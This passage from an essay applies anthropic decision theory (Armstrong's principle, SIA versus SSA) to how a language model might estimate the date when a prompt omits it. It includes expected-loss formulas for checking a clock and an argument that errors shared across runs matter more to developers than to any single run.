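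A run has no Sunday on which to choose a policy, but Armstrong's principle lets it choose as if it had planned beforehand. The principle is that if two problems have identical agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities, the agents should make the same decision in both, however the situations arose. This can work even when runs have different prompts, because Armstrong allows agents who are not identical to rely on a claim about how their decisions are connected, provided that the claim comes true if they all believe it. In Conitzer's game with the coloured rooms, always taking the later bet has an expected value, calculated in advance, of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so a run that chooses this way refuses the bet.

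SIA sometimes gives no credences when a deployment has no maximum length. Armstrong's theory still works in these cases if there is a limit to how good or bad the outcome can be.

One objection is that we asked how likely a run is to be in its first year, and Armstrong instead answers a question about what to buy. A comment on the LessWrong post makes a similar complaint about updateless decision theory, a more general theory under which an agent also chooses its policy in advance. The theory gives the driver the right plan but not the probability that he is at the first exit, so it is unsatisfying as an account of what he should believe.

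Probability is still useful to a model estimating the date, although Armstrong would reply that it is the wrong tool for these cases. His reason is that the usual arguments for having definite credences, including Dutch books, don't settle the choice between SIA and SSA. But halfers and thirders agree on the credences when the schedule of runs is known, and a user who asks how sure the model is of the year wants a number. Armstrong's method also requires a probability for each length of deployment, so somebody still has to estimate how long models stay in service. The method is most useful where the remaining dispute is how to weigh worlds with different numbers of runs.

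Others want an agent's credences to support the best policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether a causal reasoner could arrive at the policy that is best in advance by changing its self-locating beliefs, and considers beliefs about the agent's future actions as well as its present situation.

### A rule for prompts without a date

When a task depends on the date and the prompt doesn't give it, a model has four main options, and its developer has to decide which should be the default.

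| Option | Main cost | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the most likely date | Some answers will be wrong | When mistakes are expensive |
| State a range, or give an answer for each case | The reader's time | When a program needs a single date |
| Ask the user | A delay | When nobody is there to reply |
| Check a clock | A little computing time | When the model has no working tool |

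Let *p* be the model's confidence in the date it would assume, *L* the loss if that date is wrong, and *c* the cost of checking. Assuming the date has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If the clock is reliable, checking costs *c* and removes that loss. The model should therefore check when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

If the clock has a probability *e* of being wrong, checking leaves an expected loss of *eL*, so the model should check when (1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*. For example, if the clock is never wrong, checking costs one cent, and the model is 80% confident of the date, it should check when a mistake would cost more than five cents. A wrong date causes no loss when the request is to translate a word, so the model should translate it without checking.

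The same comparison applies to the other options. Suppose a user asks how old someone born in June 1990 is, the model is 50% confident in its best guess of the year, and a wrong age would cost the user 20 cents. Guessing then has an expected cost of ten cents. If checking the clock costs one cent, reading a longer answer costs two cents' worth of the user's time, and being asked for the date costs 30, the model should check the clock. If it has no clock, it should give the longer answer and say that the person turns 36 in June 2026 and 37 a year later.

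The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated. A model that is 99.9% sure of the year will check only when a mistake would cost more than 1,000 times as much as the check, or $10 in this example. Gemini 3 seemed at least that sure when it mistook 2025 for 2024. Developers should therefore base *p* on how often earlier models were right, not on the model's own confidence. It is also safer to list the kinds of task that always require a check, such as those involving deadlines, expiry dates or the latest version of something.

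### When every run makes the same mistake

The developer's decision differs from the model's in a single run because runs share the same errors. If a rule gives the wrong year in March, it gives the wrong year in nearly every undated run that month. Asking the model again doesn't help, because ten runs that agree are hardly better evidence than one.

Suppose a company runs a model 1,000 times a month to decide which certificates to renew, and its staff can repair up to 150 mistakes a month. If each run independently had a 10% chance of using the wrong date, there would be about 100 mistakes every month, and the staff could repair them all. But if all the runs use the same rule for estimating the date, and there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, there will usually be no mistakes and occasionally 1,000, of which 850 go unrepaired. The expected number of mistakes is 100 in both cases,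 but the shared rule does far more damage, and looking at one run at a time would not reveal the difference.

Shared errors can also make a correction worthwhile for the developer when it isn't for any single run. Suppose a wrong date costs five cents, a check costs one cent, and the model is rightly 90% confident of the date. The expected loss per run is half a cent, which is less than the cost of a check, so no run should check. But over a million such runs a month, the expected loss is $5,000, which an engineer could eliminate by spending an hour adding the date to the system prompt.

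If the developer can't change every prompt, because customers write their own, it can have a few runs check the date and report any mismatch with what the model would have assumed. The runs can't take turns, because none has access to what the others have done, so each has to decide at random, like the driver. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that an agent with perfect memory, acting alone, never does better by randomising, but an agent with imperfect memory may. If one run in 10,000 checks, a model with a million undated runs a month makes about three checks a day, for a total of $1 a month. A check costs more than it saves in the run that makes it, so a run optimising only its own reply would skip it. The instruction has to come from the developer, who can use a single mismatch to correct all the other runs.
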